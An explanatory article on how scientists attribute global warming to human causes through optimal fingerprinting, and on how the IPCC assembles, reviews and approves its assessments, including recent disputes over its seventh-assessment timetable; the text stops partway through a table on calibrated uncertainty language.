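A brighter sun and extra carbon dioxide could each warm the surface by 1°C, so researchers can't identify the cause from the global average temperature alone. They therefore look for a fingerprint, the pattern of change in space and time that a particular cause should produce.

The most useful way to distinguish carbon dioxide from other causes of warming is to compare temperature changes at different heights. In Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 calculation, extra carbon dioxide warmed the surface but cooled the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, because carbon dioxide there radiates heat to space. A brighter sun would warm both, because ozone in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight. A large volcanic eruption has roughly the opposite effect to carbon dioxide, because its haze absorbs heat in the stratosphere and shades the surface.

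Real measurements also contain internal variability, or noise. In 1979, Klaus Hasselmann, a German physicist who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize with Manabe, worked out how to find a predicted pattern in noisy data. He extended the method to changes that develop over time in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (1993). A climate record contains thousands of numbers that all fluctuate naturally, so if a researcher asks only whether the whole set looks unusual, the combined noise swamps the signal. If the pattern is predicted in advance, the researcher only has to test how strongly it appears.

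Hasselmann also showed that the best way to find a pattern is to give more weight to places where the climate fluctuates little. If g is the predicted pattern and C is a table of how much each measurement varies naturally and how the measurements vary together (the covariance matrix), the best set of weights is:

f = C⁻¹g

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts 1°C of warming in the Arctic and 0.5°C in the tropics. Natural fluctuations are typically 1°C in the Arctic and 0.25°C in the tropics, and the fluctuations in the two regions are unrelated. Dividing each region's predicted warming by the square of its typical fluctuation gives weights of 1/1² = 1 for the Arctic and 0.5/0.25² = 8 for the tropics. The weighted signal is then 2.2 times the typical noise. With the predicted warming as the weights, the signal would be only 1.2 times the noise.

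The method requires knowing both the expected pattern of human-caused change and the noise of natural variability, and Hasselmann assumed both were known when he derived it. He acknowledged that much of the debate over whether human influence was already detectable was about the size of natural variability. Researchers estimate this variability mainly from control simulations, because the thermometer record is short and already contains human influence. In *Detection of anthropogenic climate change using a fingerprint method*, published in the mid-1990s, Hasselmann's group put the chance that the recent surface warming was natural at less than 5%, but warned that this figure depended on the estimate of natural variability.

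### The regression

To separate several causes at once, researchers fit their patterns to the observations together. For two causes:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

Here y is the list of observed changes, x₁ and x₂ are the patterns that climate models produce for each cause, and ε is noise. The scaling factors β₁ and β₂ are the amounts by which the researcher must multiply the patterns to match the observations. Generalized least squares chooses the values that leave the smallest mismatch, after weighting each measurement by its natural variability. If X is the table whose columns are the patterns, the solution is:

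β = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. Researchers have detected a cause if the whole uncertainty range of its scaling factor is above zero. If the range also includes one, the models simulate a response of about the right size. A factor of 0.5 would mean that the models respond twice as strongly as the Earth does.

The following example uses invented temperature changes in °C.

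| | Lower atmosphere | Lower stratosphere | Upper stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas pattern | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Solar pattern | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Observed change | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Typical natural fluctuation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the lower atmosphere, either cause could explain the observed warming on its own. If the fluctuations in the three layers are unrelated, the weights are 1/0.1² = 100, 1/0.2² = 25 and 100. The least-squares solution then comes from two equations, where G stands for greenhouse gases and S for the sun:

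525β_G − 125β_S = 495

−125β_G + 225β_S = −105

The scaling factor for greenhouse gases is 0.96, with a 90% range of 0.88 to 1.04. The sun's is 0.07, with a range of −0.05 to 0.18. Only the greenhouse gas range excludes zero, so the analyst has detected the effect of greenhouse gases, at about the strength the models simulate, but not the effect of the sun. Multiplying each factor by its pattern attributes 0.96°C of the warming in the lower atmosphere to greenhouse gases and 0.07°C to the sun.

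The analyst then checks whether the remaining mismatches are small enough to be explained by natural variability. *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting* (Allen and Tett, 1999) introduced this test. In the example, the mismatches are −0.02, +0.29 and −0.05°C. Dividing each by its typical fluctuation, squaring the results and adding them gives 2.4. With three measurements and two fitted factors, natural variability alone would give a sum above 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the fit passes the test. If the models had simulated fluctuations half as large, the scaling factors would have been the same, but the sum would have been 9.8. The analyst would have concluded that the models underestimate natural variability or that the analysis had left out a cause.

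Real analyses have far more measurements than this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, reduced global temperatures from 1951 to 2020 to 696 regional five-year averages. The covariance matrix for 696 numbers has more than 242,000 separate entries, and the researchers had only 181 stretches of control simulation to estimate them from. Most statistical disputes about fingerprinting come from this shortage of simulations.

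### The 1995 assessment and the attack on it

In July 1996 Benjamin Santer, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and his colleagues published a vertical fingerprint study in *Nature*. They compared weather balloon measurements from 1963 to 1987 with simulations that included carbon dioxide, sulphate aerosols and ozone loss in various combinations. The observed pattern of a warming lower atmosphere and a cooling stratosphere resembled the simulated one, and the resemblance grew over the period. They thought people had probably caused part of this trend, but warned that natural variability was uncertain.

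Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger objected that balloon data were available for 1958 to 1995, and that strong warming in one important southern region disappeared over that longer period. Santer's group replied that the contrast between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere did not depend on the choice of years. The objection was a fair criticism of the regional detail, but it did not refute the vertical contrast.

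The IPCC had already drawn on this work in its second assessment, which governments approved in Madrid in November 1995. The assessment concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on global climate. Santer was the lead author responsible for the chapter behind this conclusion, and he revised the chapter after the Madrid meeting.

In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of a "corruption of the peer-review process". He wrote that more than 15 passages had changed or disappeared after the reviewers had accepted the text, and that the deletions removed doubts about human influence. According to one deleted sentence, no study had yet positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes. An industry lobby, the Global Climate Coalition, had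 made similar accusations that spring.

Santer and about 40 other scientists explained in the same newspaper that he had made the changes in response to written comments from governments and scientists and to the discussion in Madrid, as the IPCC's procedures required. He had dropped the chapter's closing summary, which contained some of the missing sentences, because no other chapter had one. The chapter still discussed uncertainty at length. Seitz had not taken part in the assessment or attended the Madrid meeting, and he had not asked the chapter's authors why they made the changes.

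The reply answers the charge of hidden deletion, because reviewers had asked for the revisions and the uncertainties remained in the text. Critics had a better case on procedure. The IPCC's rules did not specify how far an author could revise a chapter after the last round of review, and the US State Department had written before the Madrid meeting urging that authors modify their chapters in light of the discussion there. The scientific claim has held up independently of the chapter. Later researchers repeated the analysis with longer records, newer models and other methods, and the IPCC's statements about human influence grew firmer with each report.

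### Looking higher in the stratosphere

The early studies could not use the whole vertical pattern. When Santer began this work, neither satellites nor simulations gave reliable temperatures above about 25 kilometres, according to UCLA's *Stratospheric cooling*. Below that height, damage to the ozone layer and its later recovery also changed temperatures, which made it hard to isolate the effect of carbon dioxide.

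*Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer et al., 2023) included satellite data from altitudes of 25 to 50 kilometres, which made the human fingerprint five times easier to detect. Carbon dioxide cools these layers strongly, their internal variability is small, and the pattern of cooling differs from natural fluctuations. The satellite teams' old dispute over the lower atmosphere matters much less here because the cooling is so much larger than the noise.

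This result is very strong evidence about what caused the change. The amount of stratospheric cooling does not determine how much the surface warms, though, because surface warming also depends on feedbacks lower down.

### How much of the warming people caused

The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that people had warmed the surface by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. The observed warming was 1.06°C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate with the IPCC's methods. The table compares these figures with those of Li and colleagues, whose ranges come from a single statistical method.

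| Cause | IPCC, 2010–2019 | Li and colleagues, 2010–2020 | Annual update, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human causes | 1.07°C (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.01 to 1.25°C | 1.24°C (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Greenhouse gases | 1.0 to 2.0°C | 1.70 to 2.11°C | above 1.5°C |
| Aerosols (IPCC: all other human causes) | −0.8 to 0.0°C | −0.89 to −0.42°C | cooling |
| Sun and volcanoes | −0.1 to +0.1°C | −0.03 to +0.08°C | near zero |
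| Observed warming | 1.06°C | 1.21°C | 1.26°C |

Greenhouse gases have caused more warming than people have observed, because cooling from aerosols has offset part of it. The update's estimate of human-caused warming in 2025 is 1.37°C, with a rise of 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, human-caused warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030.

The update combines three methods. One is a version of the regression above, another fits the observed temperatures to estimates of how each forcing has changed, and the third uses the observations to adjust the warming that climate models simulate. The best estimate is the average of their central values, and its range covers all three of their ranges. The methods agree closely on the amount of warming, but the regression gives a faster recent rate because too few simulations are available to average out all the internal variability. All three methods start from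 observed surface temperatures, so their agreement is not evidence that the temperature record is correct.

### McKitrick's criticism

The economist Ross McKitrick criticized the regression method in a journal article the day after the IPCC released its 2021 report. He argued that Allen and Tett had misstated the conditions under which generalized least squares gives unbiased and efficient estimates, omitting the requirement that the noise be unrelated to the patterns. If, for example, an analyst leaves out a cause whose pattern resembles that of greenhouse gases, the regression attributes its effect to greenhouse gases. McKitrick also argued that the residual test had no precisely stated hypothesis or proven distribution, so passing it showed little. He listed six conditions that users of the method still needed to establish.

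McKitrick (2021) went further in a blog post, *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*, than in his journal article, calling the results "unreliable and largely meaningless". The article shows only that nobody has proved the method's assumptions, which is far from showing that its results are wrong.

Statisticians who reviewed the dispute found that the method holds up against much of the criticism if the control simulations are independent of the observations and estimate natural variability consistently. A poor estimate of variability still leaves the scaling factors unbiased under ordinary conditions, but makes them less precise than they could be. The statisticians also found the residual test valid for comparing simulated variability with the mismatch left after the fit.

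Two series that both drift upward can appear related when they are not, as when a country's population and its price level rise together. Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022), in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, examined whether the attribution of global warming rests on a false relationship of this kind. They tested global temperature against 13 models, found no sign that the method's standard assumptions failed, and concluded that it very likely does not.

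Li and colleagues accept one of the complaints. They call "optimal" a misnomer because researchers have to estimate the covariance matrix, and they report that the usual uncertainty ranges are too narrow. On their data, the older method's ranges were narrow enough to suggest a detectable effect from the sun and volcanoes. Their newer method, which needs less of the covariance matrix, did not detect one. Both methods detected human influence on global temperature.

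McKitrick's charge of circularity is harder to settle with statistics. He points out that the noise estimates come from models that already assume greenhouse gases have a large effect. But carbon dioxide stays constant in a control simulation, so a model's response to the gas can affect the noise only indirectly, through feedbacks such as clouds. Models with strong feedbacks also tend to fluctuate more, which makes warming harder to detect.

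The more serious possibility is that the models underestimate natural variability. Sippel (2021) pointed out that the observed trend is only about twice the typical natural fluctuation in some highly variable models. If those models are right, it is highly unlikely, but not impossible, that natural variability explains much of the warming. He and his colleagues trained a statistical method to find a fingerprint of outside influence that depends little on how variable each model is. They still detected that influence when they doubled the decadal variability. The combination of a warming lower atmosphere and a cooling upper stratosphere is further evidence, since no known internal fluctuation produces it for decades.

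### Single-cause simulations in CMIP7

The regression's patterns come from single-cause runs, which modellers coordinate through the Detection and Attribution Model Intercomparison Project (DAMIP). In CMIP's sixth phase, 17 or 18 models performed each of DAMIP's main runs, and two of the three main studies behind the IPCC's 1.07°C estimate used these runs.

*The Detection and Attribution Model Intercomparison Project (DAMIP v2.0) contribution to CMIP7* (Gillett, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) puts three runs on the fast track for the next IPCC assessment. One includes only the sun and volcanoes, another only greenhouse gases, and the third only aerosols from human activity. Each covers 1850 to 2035, following the medium scenario from 2022 onward, and groups should run each at least three times. The aerosol runs should help researchers estimate how much of the recent warming came from cleaner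 air.

DAMIP also adds runs in which only ozone or only land use changes, so the single-cause runs together cover every influence in the historical simulation. The regression assumes that the responses to separate causes add up, and researchers can test this by comparing the sum of the single-cause responses with a simulation that includes every influence.

Modelers can also run a model with every influence except one and subtract the result from the full historical run. For aerosols, this gives their effect in a world that greenhouse gases have also warmed. But both sets of runs contain internal variability, so with three runs in each, the random error is about 40% larger than in three aerosol-only runs. Gillett and colleagues mostly chose single-cause runs for this reason. The run with only the sun and volcanoes can be used in either method, because it also simulates the world without human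 influence.

### Single extreme events

Human influence is harder to detect in small areas, where natural fluctuations are larger. Li and colleagues detected it in most regions of the world but not in New Zealand, and the models overestimated it in several places, including the Russian Arctic and the Tibetan Plateau. Tracing a single heatwave or storm to human influence is harder still, because such events also happened before industrialization.

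Researchers therefore ask how much human influence has changed the probability of an event at least as extreme as the one observed. They estimate this probability in today's climate, p₁, and in a climate without human warming, p₀, from weather records and simulations. The probability ratio is:

PR = p₁/p₀

In January 2025, fires destroyed thousands of buildings around Los Angeles. World Weather Attribution, a scientific group that publishes rapid studies of extreme weather, analysed the hot, dry and windy conditions that helped the fires spread. It estimated that such conditions now occur about once in 17 years, and that the 1.3°C of global warming so far had made them about 35% more likely and 6% more intense. By these estimates, the same conditions would have occurred about once in 23 years without the warming.

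The 35% estimate is much less certain than the global estimates. Eight of the 11 models the group used showed an increase, and the uncertainty range was wide. The group released the study within weeks, before peer review. The results for extreme heat are much clearer. The same group estimated that the June 2021 heat in the Pacific Northwest would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming.

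A probability ratio (PR) also describes a class of events rather than a single one. A PR of 1.35 means that about a quarter of such fire weather (1 − 1/1.35 = 26%) would not occur without human warming, but nobody can tell whether the January 2025 episode belongs to that quarter. The Los Angeles estimate covers only the weather. The damage also depended on factors such as what started the fires, how many homes stood near flammable vegetation and how much water the firefighters had.

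## How does the IPCC produce an assessment?

Government officials can't read every journal article on the causes of warming, so they rely on assessments, in which appointed experts judge what the literature as a whole supports. American scientists wrote several assessments before the IPCC existed, and historians still argue about one of them because of who wrote its conclusions.

### The American committees

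According to Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel's *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010), the Academy's own Climate Research Board was unhappy with the Charney panel's 1979 report. Readers had taken the panel's findings for the board's official position, and the board objected to the "hurried and irregular procedures" behind them. The subject had also become political. President Carter wanted to subsidise liquid fuel made from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. Congress therefore ordered a comprehensive study in the Energy Security Act of 1980.

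The Academy gave the job to a committee of physical scientists and economists under William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Their report, *Changing Climate* (1983), kept the Charney panel's range for doubled carbon dioxide but rated the lower half as more probable. The committee saw reason for "caution, not panic", and recommended more research and no immediate change to American energy policy.

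In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg, the committee's chairman, of rewriting the summary to play down the physical scientists' concerns and favour the economists' view that people would adapt. Nierenberg's son and colleagues reply that the whole committee signed the conclusions, and that other reports of the time were just as reluctant to recommend action. In 1979, for example, a group of physicists called JASON projected 2 to 3°C of warming but still thought it too early for far-reaching measures. The son is not a neutral source, but the JASON comparison is easy to check and supports him. Both sides agree that the physics had hardly changed since 1979. The committee's milder tone came from its judgement about costs and adaptation, which Charney's panel had declined to make.

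### Why governments wanted their own panel

In 1985 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria and urged governments to start considering a treaty. They attended as individuals, so no government had to accept their conclusions. *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Agrawala, 1998) describes how American agencies split over the meeting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department took it seriously, while the Department of Energy thought the science inadequate. The agencies could agree on a new assessment by experts whom governments helped choose. Officials who feared a treaty expected such a body to be more cautious than independent scientists, while those who wanted one expected its findings to be harder to dismiss.

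The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Working Group I assesses the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of warming and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings. Governments elect a Bureau of climate experts to run each assessment cycle, which takes five to seven years or longer. Hundreds of volunteer authors write the reports.

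### From outline to final draft

A cycle begins with scoping, in which experts draft an outline of each report and governments approve it. Member states therefore influence which subjects get a chapter before writing begins. The process can be slow. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) reports that a session in Hangzhou, with the outlines for the seventh assessment on its agenda, ended more than 30 hours late.

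Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among them, weighing expertise against balance between regions, sexes and levels of experience. For the seventh assessment it picked 664 people from 3,771 nominees. Just over half of those picked come from developing countries or economies in transition. Governments can nominate people sympathetic to their views, but the Bureau can reject them, and each chapter has authors from several countries.

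The authors write three drafts, and different people review each one. The figures below are for the Working Group I report of 2021, which had 234 authors and review editors and cited more than 14,000 publications.

| Draft | Reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final | Governments | 3,158 |

Anyone can register as an expert reviewer by declaring relevant expertise, including people who reject the IPCC's conclusions. The authors must respond to every comment in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and responses. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that the authors have addressed the substantive points. The total of 78,007 comments is a poor measure of the review's quality, since many concern wording or missing references, and a reviewer can submit a large number on one chapter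 while hardly anyone reads another.

### What governments can change

Governments accept the full report without debating its text, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors put each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors can refuse any wording that no longer agrees with the chapters. Delegates can therefore soften a sentence, add a caveat, move a finding or leave it out, but they cannot insert a claim that the chapters do not support. Authors may edit chapters afterwards only to make them consistent with the summary. This rule covers the kind of revision for which Frederick Seitz attacked Benjamin Santer in 1996.

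Leaving material out of a summary can do real damage. When governments approved the Working Group III summary in Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that sorted emissions by countries' income and could have affected arguments about who should cut most. Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that about three quarters of the text on his subject had been cut. He suggested renaming the Summary for Policymakers a summary *by* policymakers. The deleted material remained in the chapter, which far fewer people read.

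Such cuts are unusual. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts with approved texts and found that the summaries generally grew, by 17 to 53%, as delegates asked for explanations and qualifications. Delegates deleted text mainly where a topic was politically sensitive and they could not agree. The approval process adds delay and caveats, but it also means that no government can easily disown the result. Rhein-Zeitung (2026) describes the approved findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise.

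### The Himalayan glaciers

The 2007 Working Group II report contained a claim that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The date came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's remarks. The passage also gave the glaciers' area as 500,000 square kilometres, about fifteen times the true figure.

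One reviewer had pointed out that the glaciers could not both vanish by 2035 and shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, as the draft stated. The Japanese government had asked how certain it was that they would vanish. The authors left the claim in, and a glaciologist's warning came too late to change the text. The claim was not in the Summary for Policymakers, so delegates from the countries below the glaciers did not check it during line-by-line approval. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

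That March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, judged the process successful overall. But it found that authors did not always properly consider reviewers' comments, that they followed the rules on unpublished sources too loosely, and that the IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised the IPCC's slow and defensive response to the error. In 2011 the IPCC created an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting mistakes. It still allows sources outside journals, because much evidence on adaptation exists only in government and company reports, but authors must check the quality of these sources.

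### The ice missing from the 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC followed its rules in its other well-known failure of 2007. Satellites had shown that glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica were flowing into the sea faster than before, but ice-sheet models could not reproduce this. Working Group I therefore assumed that the extra flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue without accelerating, and projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The previous assessment had given 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, so many readers thought the worst case had become milder.

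The summary did state that the range left out future rapid changes in ice flow. It added that if the flow increased in step with temperature, the upper end would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher, or nearly 80 centimetres in all, and that larger values were possible. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that this caveat was not enough. They thought IPCC scientists had agreed on the part of sea-level rise they could model, and that the number people quoted left out the part that mattered most to anyone building a sea wall. They wanted assessments to report expert disagreement and poorly understood risks alongside the consensus.

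The IPCC has since moved in that direction. In 2021 it gave a likely range of sea level rise for each scenario, up to about one metre by 2100. It had low confidence in projections of a rise approaching two metres, but warned that such a rise could not be ruled out if emissions were very high and the ice sheets became unstable.

### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer argued that cases like this reflect a general bias. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they ask for more evidence for dramatic claims than for dull ones. A false alarm also hurts a researcher more than an overly cautious estimate, particularly when critics are waiting for mistakes.

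Some projections fit this account. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues reported in *Arctic sea ice decline: Faster than forecast* (2007) that September Arctic sea ice shrank by 7.8% a decade between 1953 and 2006, while the models behind the 2007 assessment simulated an average decline of 2.5% a decade. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2012 that sea level had been rising about 60% faster than the IPCC's central projection.

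The old projections of global temperature that Hausfather and colleagues checked were too high about as often as they were too low. The glacier error was an overstatement, and in 2013 the IPCC concluded that its 2007 findings on increasing drought since the 1970s had probably been overstated too. It also became less confident that people had already made tropical storms more intense.

Brysse and colleagues chose their examples rather than sampling the IPCC's statements at random, and two of the four researchers had already criticised the IPCC for excessive caution. Their strongest examples concern ice, where models omitted important processes. Leaving out a process because nobody can yet simulate it may reflect ignorance rather than caution. But publishing a headline range without that process is a judgement, and there the criticism of excessive caution holds. The evidence supports a narrower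 claim, that the IPCC has tended to understate changes its models could not represent but has shown no consistent bias on temperature.

### A rival assessment in Washington

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five people to write it: John Christy and Roy Spencer, who run the UAH satellite record; Ross McKitrick, the critic of fingerprinting; the climatologist Judith Curry; and the physicist Steven Koonin. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the Earth, but argued that models exaggerate the warming, that the economic damage would be smaller than commonly believed, and that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the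 legal basis for regulating them.

Wright said he wanted an open debate and had not picked the authors because they agreed with him. The authors presented their work as a review of evidence that official assessments had neglected, and the department invited public comments. Andrew Dessler and the climate scientist Robert Kopp then organised a reply of more than 400 pages by over 85 researchers, who accused the group of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. For example, the report had found no obvious acceleration in sea level rise at American tide gauges. The critics answered that readings at single gauges vary too much to reveal the acceleration, which is clear in the global record. A separate National Academies review, published in September, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

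Environmental groups sued, and Wright disbanded the group that month. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and balanced membership. The EPA repealed its finding in February.

The energy department's group had five authors and worked for a few months. Its small size and short schedule alone don't discredit its assessment, since the Charney panel had nine members and took less time. But Charney's panel excluded the modellers whose work it reviewed, whereas the energy department's group relied on studies by its own members. IPCC authors often assess their own papers too, but they work with colleagues who disagree and must respond to outside reviewers before anyone uses the result.

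### The American withdrawal

In February 2025, for the first time, the United States sent no delegation to an IPCC session. The administration also barred ten American support staff from working on the Working Group III report, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* describes. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies, which the White House called contrary to American interests. American scientists can still take part, because universities and scientific societies with observer status can nominate them.

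The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, or more than 53 million Swiss francs. That is over four times what the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union, gave, and equals about five years of the IPCC's present budget. Spending had already exceeded contributions for several years before the withdrawal took effect. In March 2026 the head of the UN Environment Programme warned that the fund would soon run out if this continued, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026).

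### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

In the first six cycles, governments took between seven months and two years to agree on publication dates. The seventh began in July 2023, and after nearly three and a half years they have not agreed on dates for the three main reports. They disagree about the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that countries carry out every five years. The next one ends at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments narrowed seven proposals to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

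| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Reports ready for the summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Dozens of countries, including European countries and small island states, want all three reports in 2028. Under the Paris Agreement, countries promised to use the best available science in the stocktake, and without the new reports they would have to rely on assessments published in 2021 and 2022. Ministers from 35 countries wrote in a letter that separating climate policy from the IPCC's evidence would weaken international cooperation (quoted in ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports*, 2026). The scientists leading the working groups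 also support a 2028 schedule. Supporters argue that the schedule is not rushed, since this cycle has fewer special reports than the last one, which the pandemic delayed.

Asianet Newsable (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as countries that want the reports on impacts and emissions finished in 2029. They argue that overlapping reviews would overwhelm governments with few experts, and that researchers in poorer countries need a later cut-off date to get their work published and included. India's delegate also complains that the scenarios the IPCC assesses neglect rich countries' past emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC's work has uses beyond the stocktake, and that setting its schedule to suit negotiations threatens its independence.

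Several countries asking for more time are large producers of oil, gas or coal, and their opponents accuse them of stalling. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the standoff quotes the political scientist Kari de Pryck, who sees clear obstruction but also legitimate concerns about inclusion. Her second point matters because Kenya, which is not a major oil exporter, has also pressed for more time. Zambia, however, thinks a 2028 schedule could protect poorer countries if the IPCC avoided overlapping reviews and gave them more support. The least developed countries as a group also worry about delay, which casts doubt on the claim that they would mainly benefit from it.

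The stocktake's timetable somewhat weakens the case for 2028. Its technical phase ends in June of that year, so under options 1 and 4 only the physical science report would be ready for it. The other two reports could inform only the final political negotiations, a few months or weeks before the summit closes.

The IPCC decides by consensus, so a minority can block a timetable that most members support. The Addis Ababa meeting ran past its scheduled end, and delegates from small countries had to go home. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended it on 16 October without agreed dates or a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that he called it a "profound disappointment". *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that IPCC authors warned in an open letter about the shortage of money and the lack of a schedule.

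Governments resumed the session online on 1 December. According to a French diplomat cited in Boursorama's *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*, the countries seeking delay tried to pass a partial budget that would have restricted the IPCC's work. They gave up when China sided with the majority. Early on 4 December governments agreed on a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs and postponed the decision on dates to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026), citing Climate Home News, reports that they also postponed funding for some of the meetings where authors prepare the main reports.

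The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) notes that Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "misleading". He said the work could continue, but under very difficult conditions. Skea had warned in the spring that publishing all three reports before the summit would require a decision by the end of 2026.

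## What do the IPCC's words for certainty mean?

Many lines that governments approve in IPCC summaries contain terms such as "likely" or "high confidence". The IPCC gives these terms, known as calibrated language, fixed definitions because its early authors each used them in their own way.

### The first attempt

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider's guidance paper for the third assessment, *Uncertainties in the IPCC TAR*, pointed out that earlier reports had used "almost certain", "probable", "likely", "possible" and "doubtful" with no agreed meaning (Moss and Schneider, 2000). "Likely" could therefore be stronger in one chapter than in another. Readers who needed probabilities, such as economists weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, had to guess them. Moss and Schneider thought that experts should supply these probabilities, even subjective ones, because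 otherwise people who knew less would do it.

They proposed five levels of confidence, each tied to a probability. "Very high" meant at least 95%, "high" 67 to 95%, "medium" 33 to 67%, "low" 5 to 33% and "very low" less than 5%. They also warned against statements too vague to be wrong. For example, an author who knows almost nothing about El Niño could have medium confidence both that warming will make it more frequent and that warming will make it less frequent.

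Moss and Schneider also advised authors to report two schools of thought when experts disagree sharply, because a single merged range would hide the dispute. In a 1995 survey of climate sensitivity, for example, 15 of 16 scientists gave broadly similar average estimates, while the other's was radically different.

The three working groups treated the paper differently. Working Group II adopted the confidence levels, Working Group I invented its own scale of likelihood, and Working Group III used neither. The groups differed again in 2007, when Working Group III described only the amount of evidence and agreement because it thought that research on human choices could not support probabilities.

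### The 2010 guidance note

The IPCC revised its guidance after the InterAcademy Council's review. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) has authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence are consistent. Authors then use the two ratings to judge a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", without a formula. These levels no longer stand for probabilities.

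The likelihood scale does give probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". In the 2001 report, "likely" meant 66–90%. Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

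Likelihood and confidence are different. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can say so with very high confidence. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best guess, but we would have low confidence in it.

The scale an author may use depends on how much is known. Authors who know only the direction of a change or its rough size give a level of confidence. If measurements, model runs or a survey of experts support a probability, they give a likelihood, but only when their confidence is high or very high. A "likely" with no stated confidence level therefore implies at least high confidence. Authors who cannot assign a confidence level report only the evidence and agreement. No author should use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Authors can state an overwhelmingly supported finding as a fact.

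### The sentence on human influence

The IPCC's best-known use of these words is its statement on whether people have warmed the climate.

| Year | Claim | Wording | Defined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
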